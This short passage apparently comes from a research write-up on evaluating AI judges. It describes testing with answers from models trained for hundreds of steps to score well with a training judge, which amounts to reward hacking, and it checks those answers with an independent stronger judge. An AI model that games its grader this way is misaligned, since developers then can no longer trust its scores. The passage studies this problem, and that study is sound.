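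These tests used answers from models trained for hundreds of steps to score well with the training judge, which is closer to the problem developers face than using answers someone wrote as attacks. The stronger judge came from another company and wasn't used in training, so it was reasonably independent, although it also graded against rubrics.
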